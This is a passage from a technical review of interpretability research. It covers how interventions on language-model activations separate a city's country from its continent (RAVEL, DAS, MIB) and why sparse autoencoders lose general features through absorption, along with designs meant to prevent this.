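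Only the edits give direct evidence of what a network uses. The right angles and the order of the eigenvalues describe a table of word vectors that stays the same whatever prompt the network processes, and accuracy measures only what a linear map can read. For the two Llama models, edits succeeded more than half the time in every domain except research topics, which is good evidence that the directions affect these models' answers.

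This does not show that the directions are nested. In one successful edit, Sakata and colleagues changed the country of Silvassa, an Indian city, to Japan. The score measured only whether Japan became more probable than India, not whether the region changed from Southern Asia to Eastern Asia. The region should change if the network nests countries inside regions, or if it computes the region from the country after the edit. If it stores the two separately, the edit could change the country and leave the region as Southern Asia.

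## Can a network's country be changed without its continent?

Sakata and colleagues judged their edit of Silvassa by the country alone, so they did not measure its side effects on other attributes. *RAVEL* does measure them. After each intervention, Huang and colleagues ask the model about the attribute they meant to change and about the others.

### How *RAVEL* works

Besides cities, the dataset contains 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations, with four or five attributes each. A laureate, for example, has a field, an award year, a birth year, a country of birth and a gender. Some prompts ask for an attribute, while others are Wikipedia sentences that only mention the city.

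Huang and colleagues kept the entities and prompts that Llama 2 7B handled best. For cities, this left 800 entities and 90 prompt templates, on which the model was right 97.1% of the time. When the model answers wrongly after an intervention, the intervention is therefore usually the cause.

Each trial is an interchange intervention. The *base* prompt asks about one city, such as Paris, and the *source* prompt mentions the city that supplies the new value, such as Tokyo. For an attribute *A*, the scores are:

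- **Cause(*A*)**: among trials that ask about *A*, the share in which the answer changes to the source city's value.
- **Iso(*A*)**, short for isolation: among trials that ask about another attribute, the share in which the answer keeps the base city's value, averaged over all the other attributes.
- **Disentangle(*A*)** = ½ [Cause(*A*) + Iso(*A*)].

For a perfect score on country, the model must place Paris in Japan and still give its continent as Europe and its language as French. The overall score averages Disentangle over the attributes of each kind of entity, and then over the five kinds.

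The two test settings are *Entity*, which combines prompts used to train the method with new cities, and *Context*, which combines cities used in training with new prompts.

### Searching for the right part of the activation

Huang and colleagues compared methods that differ in how they choose which part to swap. The simplest method swaps the whole activation at the last token of the city's name. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most, and a sparse autoencoder provides latents. A classifier then selects the directions or latents that best predict the attribute. An adversarial probe looks for directions whose removal makes the attribute hard to predict. Binary masking learns which of the activation's individual numbers to swap.

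*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns the directions themselves, using the model's answers as feedback:

1. Start with *k* random directions of length 1, all at right angles, and stack them as the rows of a matrix *W*.
2. Swap the readings along these directions: **h**(new) = (*I* − *W*ᵀ*W*) **h**(base) + *W*ᵀ*W* **h**(source).
3. Run the rest of the model and see how probable it makes the source city's value.
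4. Adjust *W* to make that value more probable, leaving the model's own weights alone, and repeat with other pairs of cities.

With *k* = 1, step 2 is the single-direction swap from the first section. Huang and colleagues tried values of *k* from 32 to 2,048 in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Swapping more dimensions generally raised Cause and lowered Iso.

DAS is trained only to change the target attribute. The multi-task version, MDAS, also penalises changes to the others:

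loss = loss for Cause(*A*) + average loss for Iso over the other attributes.

When the target is country, MDAS therefore learns to produce impossible combinations. For example, a swap from Tokyo into Paris trains it to give "Japan" as the country and "Europe" as the continent.

### Results on Llama 2 7B

These results date from 2024, and much newer models are now available. The table gives the overall scores out of 100.

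| Method | Entity | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Binary masking | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task binary masking | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

For country and continent, the Cause and Iso scores were as follows.

| Target and method | Cause / Iso, Entity | Cause / Iso, Context |
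|---|---|---|
| Country, DAS | 83.8 / 30.1 | 89.3 / 17.7 |
| Country, MDAS | 65.6 / 82.7 | 70.7 / 70.5 |
| Continent, DAS | 86.4 / 67.3 | 84.9 / 58.9 |
| Continent, MDAS | 69.2 / 92.1 | 64.9 / 86.6 |

Changing the country with DAS usually changed other attributes too. MDAS largely prevented this, but changed the country less often, with Cause falling by 18 points on new cities. So the activation has a part that can be used to change the country while mostly preserving the other attributes.

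With DAS, swapping the part for any city attribute also tended to change the continent and the timezone. Swapping the continent changed the timezone 62% of the time, which is unsurprising since most of the timezone names begin with a continent. MDAS removed most of these effects, but none of the five supervised methods, including MDAS, could separate country from language or latitude from longitude. Country determines continent but is only correlated with language, yet language was harder to separate from country. So how tightly two attributes are linked in the world does not reliably predict how hard they are to separate in this network.

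The results also depended on the layer. In early layers, the parts that MDAS found for the country failed on new cities. The Cause score was relatively high from layer 8 onward, and the Iso score rose from 0.5 at that layer to 0.8 at layer 16. Huang and colleagues conclude that the network gradually disentangles the attributes.

A rule could produce the same pattern if the network retrieves the country first and then looks up the other attributes from it between layers 8 and 16. Replacing the country at layer 8 would change those attributes because the lookup has not happened yet, but replacing it at layer 16 would not, because the results are already stored. The rise in Iso would then reflect when the lookup happens, even if the attributes were never mixed together.

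### What the score rewards

The four-country world has twelve swaps between different countries, and only four of them stay on the same continent. A network that always updates the continent along with the country gets a Cause of 1 for country. Its Iso is only 1/3, because the continent changes in the other eight swaps, so its Disentangle score is (1 + 1/3)/2 = 0.67. A network that changes only the country, answering "Japan" and "Europe", gets 1.0.

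Even a damaged network can score higher than the coherent one. If the swap changed the country correctly but made the network's answers about the continent random, Iso would be 1/2 and the score would be 0.75.

Continent edits do worse. When the two cities are on different continents, no city can have the new continent and the old country. A coherent edit that changes the continent must therefore change the country too, so it gets a Cause of 1 and an Iso of 0, which average to 0.5. An intervention that does nothing also scores 0.5, with a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1.

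The penalty is smaller in the full dataset, where continent is one of five attributes that count towards the country's Iso. If one swap in six stays on the same continent and the other four attributes never change, a network that updates the continent correctly would have an Iso of (4 + 1/6)/5 = 0.83 and a score of 0.92. MDAS's Iso for country on new cities was also 0.83, so we can't tell from this average whether the continent changed. But the results for individual pairs show that MDAS mostly left the continent unchanged.

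Changing a city's country should also change attributes other than its continent. A city at the latitude and longitude of Paris cannot be in Japan, so its coordinates must change. Its language and timezone would almost certainly change as well. DAS's low Iso for country may therefore reflect many changes that geography requires, along with real damage.

One defence of the score is that Huang and colleagues use it to test whether a network stores attributes separately, and an impossible combination can be good evidence that it does. They don't claim that the edited city makes sense. They also accept that there may be no part of the activation that scores perfectly on both Cause and Iso, and they treat inseparability as "an insight into how knowledge is structured in the model".

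This defence works when researchers examine one pair of attributes at a time. It is less convincing when they use the score to rank methods, since a method that correctly found a rule from country to continent would score lower than one that bypassed the rule. Huang and colleagues favour methods that disentangle attributes more, assuming the methods are faithful to the network, but they may not be. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* cites earlier evidence that swapping a subspace can change an answer through a pathway unrelated to the attribute the subspace is named after.

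### Forty cities in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested only country and continent. They used 40 cities with single-token names for which GPT-2 small gave the correct country and continent. For each attribute, they divided 1,600 interventions, one for each ordered pair of cities, into training, validation and test sets. They compared DAS, the model's individual neurons and four public sparse autoencoders, using a learned mask to choose what to swap. The table gives percentages for layer 1.

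| Units swapped | Country swap: country changed / continent kept | Continent swap: continent changed / country kept |
|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 94 / 93 | 94 / 99 |
| Neurons | 96 / 46 | 48 / 97 |
| OpenAI autoencoder | 95 / 51 | 49 / 97 |
| Apollo autoencoder, version 1 | 84 / 24 | 24 / 81 |
| Apollo autoencoder, version 2 | 86 / 33 | 32 / 82 |
| Bloom autoencoder | 49 / 36 | 37 / 52 |

Averaging the two percentages gives the neurons a score of about 72, but this may not reflect any separation of country from continent. The mask swapped 89% of the neurons to change the country and only 12% to change the continent. Swapping every neuron in the first case and none in the second would always give the intended country, but would give the intended continent only when the two cities shared one. If just under half of the pairs shared a continent, this would produce almost exactly the neurons'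 results. The score of 72 would then be the real-data counterpart of 0.67 in the four-country world. The same applies to the OpenAI autoencoder, which did about as well as the neurons.

The other autoencoders did worse, partly because they damaged the activation before any swap. GPT-2 lost about half of its correct answers when the Bloom autoencoder just rebuilt the layer 1 activation. A sparse dictionary may also lack a reliable latent for the general attribute.

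DAS clearly separated the two attributes. If just under half of the pairs shared a continent, then more than 85% of the country swaps between continents must have left the old continent in place. GPT-2 small can therefore be put into a state in which it gives Japan as a city's country and Europe as its continent. But the training and test sets used the same 40 cities, and GPT-2 small's activations have 768 numbers, so DAS could easily have fit each city individually. The *Entity* results for Llama 2 are better evidence that the separation extends to new cities, but they are less clear-cut.

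Later work on autoencoders uses *RAVEL* in a modified form. The version in the test suite SAEBench, described in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), switches latents off instead of swapping their values. It also calls preservation of the other attribute "disentangle" and the combined score "isolation", so its figures are not directly comparable with those of Huang and colleagues. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) trained autoencoders with a penalty that reduced feature absorption, but the autoencoders' *RAVEL* scores stayed about the same. The averaged score may therefore be too coarse to show whether a latent for Europe still responds to French cities.

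### A causal model with no link

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) included *RAVEL*'s cities in a broader benchmark for interpretability methods. It kept three attributes (continent, country and language) and tested Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

*MIB* compares a network with an explicit causal model of the task. For cities, that model takes the city's name and the requested attribute, retrieves the continent, country and language in parallel, and outputs the requested one. It has no link from country to continent. The expected answers come from this model, so when the country is swapped from France to Japan, the correct continent is still Europe, and a network that answered Asia would be marked wrong.

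Half of the prompts are about the target attribute and half are about another. The score is the percentage of answers that match the causal model. The table gives the result for the best layer.

| Units swapped | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
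| Individual numbers | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Autoencoder latents | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

DAS isolated the continent much better than the country in both models. This gap would arise if the models derived the continent from the country, because changing the country would then also change the continent, while changing the continent would leave the country alone. The gap could also have other causes, since there are far fewer possible continents than countries, and the country was also hard to separate from the language in Llama 2. In GPT-2 small, DAS isolated each attribute from the other almost equally well.

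We can estimate how much the missing link could lower a score. Suppose prompts about other attributes divide evenly between continent and language, and one country swap in six stays on the same continent. A network that updated the country and continent correctly and kept the language would score ½ + ¼ × ⅙ + ¼ = 0.79. If it also updated the language every time, it would score 0.54. DAS's scores for country, 0.67 and 0.64, fall between these values, so they could reflect coherent updating, imperfect separation or a mixture of both.

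Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may not contain the proposed causal models in exactly that form. One could add a second model with a link from country to continent and see which model matches the networks better. Their predictions would differ only when a country is swapped for one on another continent and the prompt asks about the continent.

### Side effects between unrelated concepts

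Some side effects don't come from a link between attributes. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied four concepts that can occur in any combination: a sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar and controlled how often positive sentiment and science appeared together. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

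By standard measures of correlation, the latents looked well separated. Most responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over about ten latents. The researchers then set the latent most correlated with each concept value to five times its highest activation and used probes in the final layer to measure the effect on every concept. They defined selectivity as

selectivity = |effect on the target value| / sum of |effects on values of the other concepts|.

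Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the autoencoder and the correlation in the training data, so the combined side effects were larger than the intended effect in every setting. The side effects are summed over seven to nine values, so at a selectivity of 0.29, a typical unrelated value moved roughly 40% to 50% as much as the target. Some individual latents were much more selective. The intervention was also very strong, whereas an interchange intervention copies readings that occur on real inputs.

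For the pairs of latents tested, the effect of changing both was almost exactly the sum of the effects of changing each alone (*R*² between 0.98 and 1). Effects can add in this way even when neither latent controls only one concept. For example, if one latent raises positive sentiment by 3 and past tense by 1, and another raises past tense by 3 and positive sentiment by 1, changing both raises each concept by 4, which is the sum of the separate effects.

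This limits what we can learn about country and continent from separate directions. Even if the two attributes occupied parts of the activation that did not interact, changing the country could still change the answer about the continent. It also means that a changed continent is not enough to show that the network follows a rule, since the change could be a stray effect like those between tense and sentiment. Only the particular continent in the answer can help to distinguish a stray effect from rule-following.

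### Newer methods and models

Methods have improved since *RAVEL* appeared, but they usually still aim to change one attribute while preserving the others. *HyperDAS* (2025) uses a second network to choose which tokens to intervene on, and beats MDAS on *RAVEL*. A single version trained on all five kinds of entity also beats MDAS, though it scores 4% lower than separate versions for each kind. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) trains MDAS on Llama-3.1-8B to change a city's language while preserving its country, continent, timezone and coordinates. It samples pairs that test the language five times as often as pairs that test the other attributes.

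*Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl, 2026) applies Cause and Iso to categories in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. One task changes what kind of thing an entity is, and another changes the parent of a category. The dataset has about 1,100 subjects for each task, with other attributes that the intervention should preserve. In one example, the intervention swaps in Australia's category while the model processes Amsterdam. The model should then classify Amsterdam as a country but still answer that it belongs to the Netherlands.

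DAS and its variants gave the strongest results, including on new subjects and new prompts, but they only partly separated an entity's category from its other attributes. Training on several objectives and intervening on several neighbouring layers each improved the balance between changing one attribute and preserving the others. Performance varied considerably between categories.

Incomplete separation is even harder to interpret here than with cities, because a thing's category determines which attributes it can have. Zhang and colleagues choose the attributes to preserve according to the original category. If Amsterdam became a country, some of those attributes might no longer apply, and a network that stopped attributing them to Amsterdam would score lower on Iso.

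*Programmable Semantic Interventions* matches supervised methods on *MIB* without needing a prepared answer for each pair of prompts. The researcher lists the possible answers and writes a rule for how an intervention should change them, and the method reads the expected answers from the model itself. For cities, the paper suggests a gated rule in which the model should give the source city's answer if the prompt asks about the target attribute, and otherwise keep its own answer. Under this rule, changing a French city's country to Japan must again leave its continent as Europe. But the researcher can also specify the result for each combination of base and source values, so the same method could instead require the continent to change with the country.

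### Scoring the two kinds of swap separately

A fairer test would separate country swaps within a continent from those between continents. If a swap changes a city's country from France to Germany, the continent should stay the same whether or not the network links the two attributes, so any change is an error. If a swap changes the country from France to Japan, the test should record whether the model answers "Asia", "Europe" or something else, and should count neither "Asia" nor "Europe" as wrong.

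In the four-country world, three networks that all change the country correctly would give these results.

| What the network does | Within a continent: continent unchanged | Between continents: new continent | Between continents: old continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates the continent to match | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Keeps the old continent | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Guesses the continent | 50% | 50% | 50% |

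The current score ranks guessing above updating the continent to match the new country. If country changes within a continent are scored separately from changes between continents, errors on the first kind reveal guessing, and answers on the second show whether the continent changes with the country.

The results of continent edits need to be divided in a similar way. After a change from Europe to Asia, the test should record whether the country stays France, becomes an Asian country or becomes something else. It should accept any Asian country, such as Japan or China.

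The test also needs an attribute that the country does not determine, such as whether the city has more than a million inhabitants. Without one, the researcher could not distinguish a network that links country to continent from one in which the intervention had swapped the whole activation. All the other city attributes in *RAVEL* depend on location, so they are poor controls.

MDAS's results on swaps between continents partly reflect its training, because it learns from examples in which the continent stays the same after every country swap. Researchers could instead train only on swaps within a continent, where both views predict the same answer, and then test on swaps between continents. The learned part might still include the continent by accident, because this training would not penalize that. Using the fewest dimensions that still change the country could reduce this risk.

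Repeating the test at each layer would help show whether the network looks up the continent from the country. If it does, swapping the country in an early layer should also change the continent, but swapping it after the lookup should leave the old continent in place. If it doesn't, swapping only the country should leave the continent unchanged at every layer.

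## Why sparse dictionaries lose the general feature, and designs meant to keep it

Sparse autoencoders separated country from continent less well than DAS did, probably in part because training rewards them for reconstructing each activation from few latents. An autoencoder can often use fewer latents if its "Europe" latent does not activate on French cities, and a researcher who monitors Europe through that latent will then miss those cities.

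### The training objective and feature splitting

An autoencoder works in two steps. The encoder computes **z** = ReLU(*W***h** + **b**), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as **ĥ** = *D***z**, usually with a constant added. In the standard version, training minimises

loss = ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + … + |*z*ₘ|).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the latents' activations, weighted by λ. Researchers usually fix the length of each dictionary direction at 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations. A *TopK* autoencoder has no such penalty. It keeps the *k* largest entries of **z** and sets the others to zero, so it must reconstruct each input from at most *k* latents.

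Neither version measures whether a latent corresponds to a concept. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) describe sparsity as an imperfect proxy for interpretability and attribute several problems to it.

One of these is *feature splitting*. A small dictionary may have one latent for punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks and none for punctuation in general. Bussmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which doubling the size of a dictionary mostly produced narrower versions of existing latents, and only about a third of the latents in the larger dictionary represented something new.

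Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found one latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L", and anyone who wants to detect the letter can use both. *Feature absorption* is harder to notice because the general latent still exists and looks right on most examples, but fails to activate on some that it should cover.

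### How the "Europe" latent loses France

Let **e** be a unit vector for Europe and **f** a unit vector for whatever distinguishes France from the rest of Europe. The two are at right angles, as hierarchical orthogonality requires. Suppose 20% of European inputs are French. French inputs have activation **e** + **f**, and all other European inputs have activation **e**.

An autoencoder with two latents can store this in two ways.

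| | Separate latents | Merged latent |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary directions | **e** and **f** | **e** and (**e** + **f**)/√2 |
| Active on French inputs | Both | The merged latent only |
| Active on other European inputs | "Europe" | "Europe" |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents per European input | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Summed activation per European input | 1.2 | 1.08 |

The merged latent needs an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41 to reconstruct **e** + **f**, so the average summed activation is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.41 = 1.08. Merging makes the code sparser by either measure, and the reconstruction is still perfect.

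The encoder can keep the "Europe" latent inactive on French inputs by taking the input's dot product with **e** − **f** instead of **e**. The result is 1 for a non-French European input and 1 − 1 = 0 for a French one. The latent then represents "European but not French", although someone who looked only at its strongest examples would probably label it "Europe".

Chanin and colleagues prove that the standard penalty favours even a small step in this direction. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The "Europe" latent reads along **e** − δ**f**, and the "France" latent adds **f** + δ**e** to the reconstruction. On French inputs the "Europe" latent then has an activation of 1 − δ and the "France" latent supplies the missing δ, so the reconstruction is exact for every δ. The average summed activation is

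0.8 + 0.2 × (2 − δ) = 1.2 − 0.2δ,

which falls steadily from 1.2 to 1.0. The last figure is below 1.08 because the proof lets the merged direction be longer than 1. With the length fixed at 1, the sum is 0.8 + 0.2 × [1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)], which also falls all the way, from 1.2 to 1.08.

If every European input has a country latent, the "Europe" latent can disappear. Suppose half of the European inputs are French and half are German, and each country has its own detail, at right angles to **e** and to the other country's detail. Separate latents for Europe and the two details require two active latents per input, with a summed activation of 2. Merged latents for France and Germany require only one, with an activation of 1.41. A "Europe" latent would then have nothing left to reconstruct, and a monitor for Europe would have to combine the latents for every European country.

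The autoencoder still keeps the information about Europe, since the merged latent's direction contains **e**. The nested account gives France this same direction, so replacing the latent with a merged latent for Japan also replaces Europe with Asia. But a researcher who tries to move a French city to Asia by switching off the "Europe" latent and switching on the "Asia" latent will find "Europe" already off, and the latent for France will keep adding the European direction.

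Chanin and colleagues observed absorption in a toy model with four features, where the specific feature appeared in a fifth of the general feature's inputs, as in the example above. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but when the specific feature occurred only alongside the general one, it merged the two in the way the derivation predicts. A variant of TopK also merged features this way in a larger toy model, so the effect does not depend on the standard penalty.

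A weaker version of the same pattern appears without strict determination. In another experiment, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent activated at 1.00 when its feature occurred alone and at 0.67 when both occurred. This suggests that strongly correlated attributes are also at risk.

### Measuring absorption with first letters

Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in real language models, using the first letters of words. A word determines its first letter, just as a country determines its continent, and the correct answer is always known. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and examined the activation at that word. The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained by Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

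One of these autoencoders had a latent that seemed to stand for "starts with S". It was active on most of those words but not on "short", where a latent for the word "short" was active instead. The second latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the first latent's. But its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed roughly as much of the S direction as the first latent did on other words.

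Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer about the first letter. But once the researchers had removed the S direction from the latent, switching it off had no significant effect. The latent therefore affected this task through the part it shared with other words beginning with S.

To measure splitting, Chanin and colleagues trained a probe on the single most useful latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever one more latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines the share of detected words that start with the letter and the share of words starting with the letter that the probe detects.

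They measured absorption as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations.
2. Find the latent that best tracks the letter, or the group of latents if the feature has split.
3. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent.
4. Estimate how much switching off each of the other latents would lower the model's preference for the correct letter.
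5. Count the word as absorbed if the most influential latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. It probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out cases where several latents absorb the letter together or where the main latent is only weakened. It also cannot be applied after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the letter information to the answer position.

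Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including smaller sets trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher when the dictionary had more latents and when fewer latents were active per input. Allowing more active latents is only a partial remedy, and no autoencoder matched the linear probe. Letter latents in the sparsest autoencoders were usually right when active but missed many words, while those in the densest covered more words but were often active on wrong ones.

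Absorption may also explain why edits succeed only on some words, since switching off a latent has no effect on a word where it is already inactive. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter in the model's answer by switching off the latent for the correct letter and switching on the latent for another. This worked better with the smaller dictionary. In the best cases the average effect was substantial, but the edit changed the answer completely for some words and not at all for others.

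### When is merging cheaper?

In the derivation, each input has at most one country. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider inputs that contain several members of a family at once, such as an apple, a banana and a pear. Each member's direction is the sum of a shared direction **v** and a detail of length α, and all the details are at right angles to **v** and to one another. For an input with *k* members, they compare two options, with a price λ for each active latent:

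- One latent per member gives a perfect reconstruction and costs λ*k*.
- A single latent for the family costs λ but leaves out the details, which adds an error of α²*k*.

The family latent is cheaper when

λ ≥ α²*k*/(*k* − 1).

For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.50 with two members and 0.33 with four. With one member there is no threshold, because both options need one active latent and only the specific latent rebuilds the input exactly. An activation about a single city contains one country, so this kind of merging would not lower the loss for it, but it might for a sentence that lists several countries.

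Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, but here the general feature absorbs the specific ones. They state that their theorem does not predict the kind that Chanin and colleagues found. Together, the two analyses show that favoring few active latents can make a dictionary lose either its general or its specific features, depending on how often the specific ones occur together.

The evidence for the threshold is mixed. On synthetic data, the point at which the family latent began to give a lower loss was within 15% of the prediction in all 30 settings. This test mainly checks the arithmetic, because it compares the losses of the same two options on random samples. Trained TopK autoencoders came within one step of the prediction in 12 of 16 settings.

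Zhang and colleagues also tested word families from WordNet on public autoencoders for Pythia-160m, a small language model. For each family, they measured how much better the dictionary's directions matched the family's shared direction than its members' individual directions. The theory predicts that this gap shrinks as the threshold rises. On held-out families, the correlation was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, and random regroupings of the words did not reproduce it. These figures control for family size, so they probably reflect how distinct the members are more than how many occur at once. An earlier, preregistered measure gave a correlation of +0.41, the opposite of the prediction. The researchers traced that result to family size and then developed the new measure.

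Training is also not guaranteed to find the dictionary with the lower loss. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on synthetic activations with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. In most settings, some features occurred only with a more general one. None of the autoencoders recovered all the features, and none merged a pair.

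The autoencoders reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but they used about 12 to 28 times as many active latents as there were features present, and few latents matched any single feature. Changing the share of nested features had almost no effect. Doubling the training time in one setting did not help, and neither did a more common training procedure in 3,300 further runs.

Plascencia concludes that trained autoencoders need not reach the minimum that theory describes. The experiment is a weaker test of absorption itself, for two reasons. A specific feature was present in only one in 32 of its general feature's inputs, compared with a fifth in the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, so merging would have saved much less. Also, if an autoencoder has not learned a latent for the general feature, the experiment cannot test whether that latent would stop firing.

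### The soft form

A general latent can also weaken without turning off completely. Suppose French inputs vary in how strongly French they are, so the activation is **e** + *s***f**. In a half-absorbed dictionary, with δ = 0.5, the "Europe" latent activates at 1 − 0.5*s*. This is 0.75 for a weakly French input (*s* = 0.5) and 0.25 for a strongly French one (*s* = 1.5), although both are equally European. The "France" latent supplies the rest of **e**, so the problem doesn't show up in the reconstruction error. A monitor that flags inputs when the "Europe" latent reaches 0.5 would miss the most strongly French ones.

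Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, named this *soft absorption* and looked for it in autoencoders trained on image models. They calculated the rank correlation between the parent's activation and the strongest child's on inputs where at least one child latent was active. If a tennis racket is evidence of tennis, a stronger "racket" latent should usually come with a stronger "tennis" latent. In ordinary TopK autoencoders the correlation was low, and the child's activation often exceeded the parent's.

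A correlation can be low even when the autoencoder is not at fault, because a picture may show an egg clearly while leaving it uncertain whether the egg is a chicken's. Grandien and colleagues therefore treat their scores as averages over many images and do not expect every image to follow the rule. They got similar results with three image encoders (CLIP, DINOv2 and the one in Gemma-4 E2B), which suggests that the problem comes from how the autoencoders are trained.

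### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann and colleagues try to protect general latents with a different training objective. A *Matryoshka* autoencoder, named after the Russian dolls, has a single list of latents but several nested dictionaries: perhaps the first 1,000 latents, the first 10,000 and the whole list. Each dictionary must rebuild the input without the latents outside it. The loss is the sum of their reconstruction errors,

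loss = Σ ‖**h** − **ĥ**(first *m* latents)‖²,

over all the chosen sizes *m*, plus a small term that keeps latents from falling permanently silent. A limit on the number of active latents, or a penalty, keeps the representation sparse.

The two-latent example shows why this helps. Let the smaller dictionary contain only the "Europe" latent and the larger one contain both.

| | Separate latents | Merged latent |
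|---|---|---|
| Average error of the smaller dictionary | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 |
| Average error of the larger dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents per European input | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The smaller dictionary leaves out only the French detail if the latents are separate, but it leaves out everything about French inputs if they are merged, because the "Europe" latent then doesn't activate on those inputs. Merging reduces the number of active latents by 0.2 but adds 0.2 to the error, so it lowers the total loss only if the penalty per active latent is above 1. In an ordinary autoencoder, merging lowers the loss at any penalty above 0.

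This protection depends on where the latents are in the list. If the smallest dictionary already contains both latents, merging them adds no error. One of the two versions that Bussmann and colleagues tried samples new dictionary sizes for every training batch, which moves the boundaries and should protect more pairs.

In a toy model with a tree of features, an ordinary autoencoder absorbed general features, while the Matryoshka version recovered nearly all the true directions. In a small model trained on children's stories, absorption developed as ordinary autoencoders got larger. With 300 latents, one latent was active on "she", "girl" and female names. With 1,000, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent.

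Bussmann and colleagues also compared autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B that averaged 40 active latents per input. The Matryoshka version had a much lower absorption rate, and its directions overlapped less. It left slightly more of the variation in the activations unexplained and took somewhat longer to train. Its results on practical tasks, such as removing a chosen concept, often held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while the results of other designs got worse.

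Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, note that the latents can still be redundant and can differ from one training run to the next. They trained Matryoshka autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B in seven cycles, each time keeping the latents that contributed most to the model's predictions. The dictionaries had about 65,000 latents, and a core of 197 lasted through the final cycles.

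Protecting the general feature may also make specific ones easier to lose. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, if the smallest dictionary reliably contains the family direction, each detail is worth an extra latent only while λ is below α². For α = 0.5 and two members, protecting the family direction lowers the threshold from 0.50 to 0.25.

### Gated two-level autoencoders

A Matryoshka autoencoder does not record which latent is the parent of which. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build this relation into the design, which they base on the nested geometry that Park and colleagues described. In their *hierarchical sparse autoencoder*, or H-SAE, every general latent has a small dictionary of its own. The autoencoder processes an activation in four steps:

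1. The top level selects the *k* most active general latents.
2. Each selected latent projects the activation onto a small subspace that belongs to it.
3. The small dictionary in that subspace, with 16 or 64 latents, selects its single most active entry.
4. The reconstruction adds up all the general directions and the specific details.

For a French city, the "Europe" latent might contribute **e** and its selected sub-latent **f**. The sub-latent can be active only when "Europe" is, so it cannot replace "Europe". Merging the two also brings less benefit, because the limit *k* counts only general latents, and each of those comes with a specific one for almost no extra computation. Another term in the loss trains the top level to rebuild the input by itself, so that general latents do more than switch on their small dictionaries.

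Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B as it processed Wikipedia articles in several languages. The H-SAEs reconstructed the activations better than TopK autoencoders at every size tested. They needed very little extra computation, because only the small dictionaries belonging to active latents run. In one example, a general latent for marriage had sub-latents for divorce, engagement and marriage itself, and was also active on the Hindi and Serbian words for a wedding.

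The gate links a general latent only to its own sub-latents. The top level can still have one latent for Europe and another for France, with French cities as sub-latents of the second. "France" could then absorb "Europe" as before. With only two levels, the design also can't nest city, country and continent in a single chain.

Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Digging Deeper*, use a similar gated autoencoder to find more specific concepts in models trained only with labels for general ones. Their method found ingredients such as "apple" and then varieties such as "red apple". When a user tells the resulting model that a specific concept is present, the model can also update the parent concept. Ordinary concept bottleneck models lack this link between concepts.

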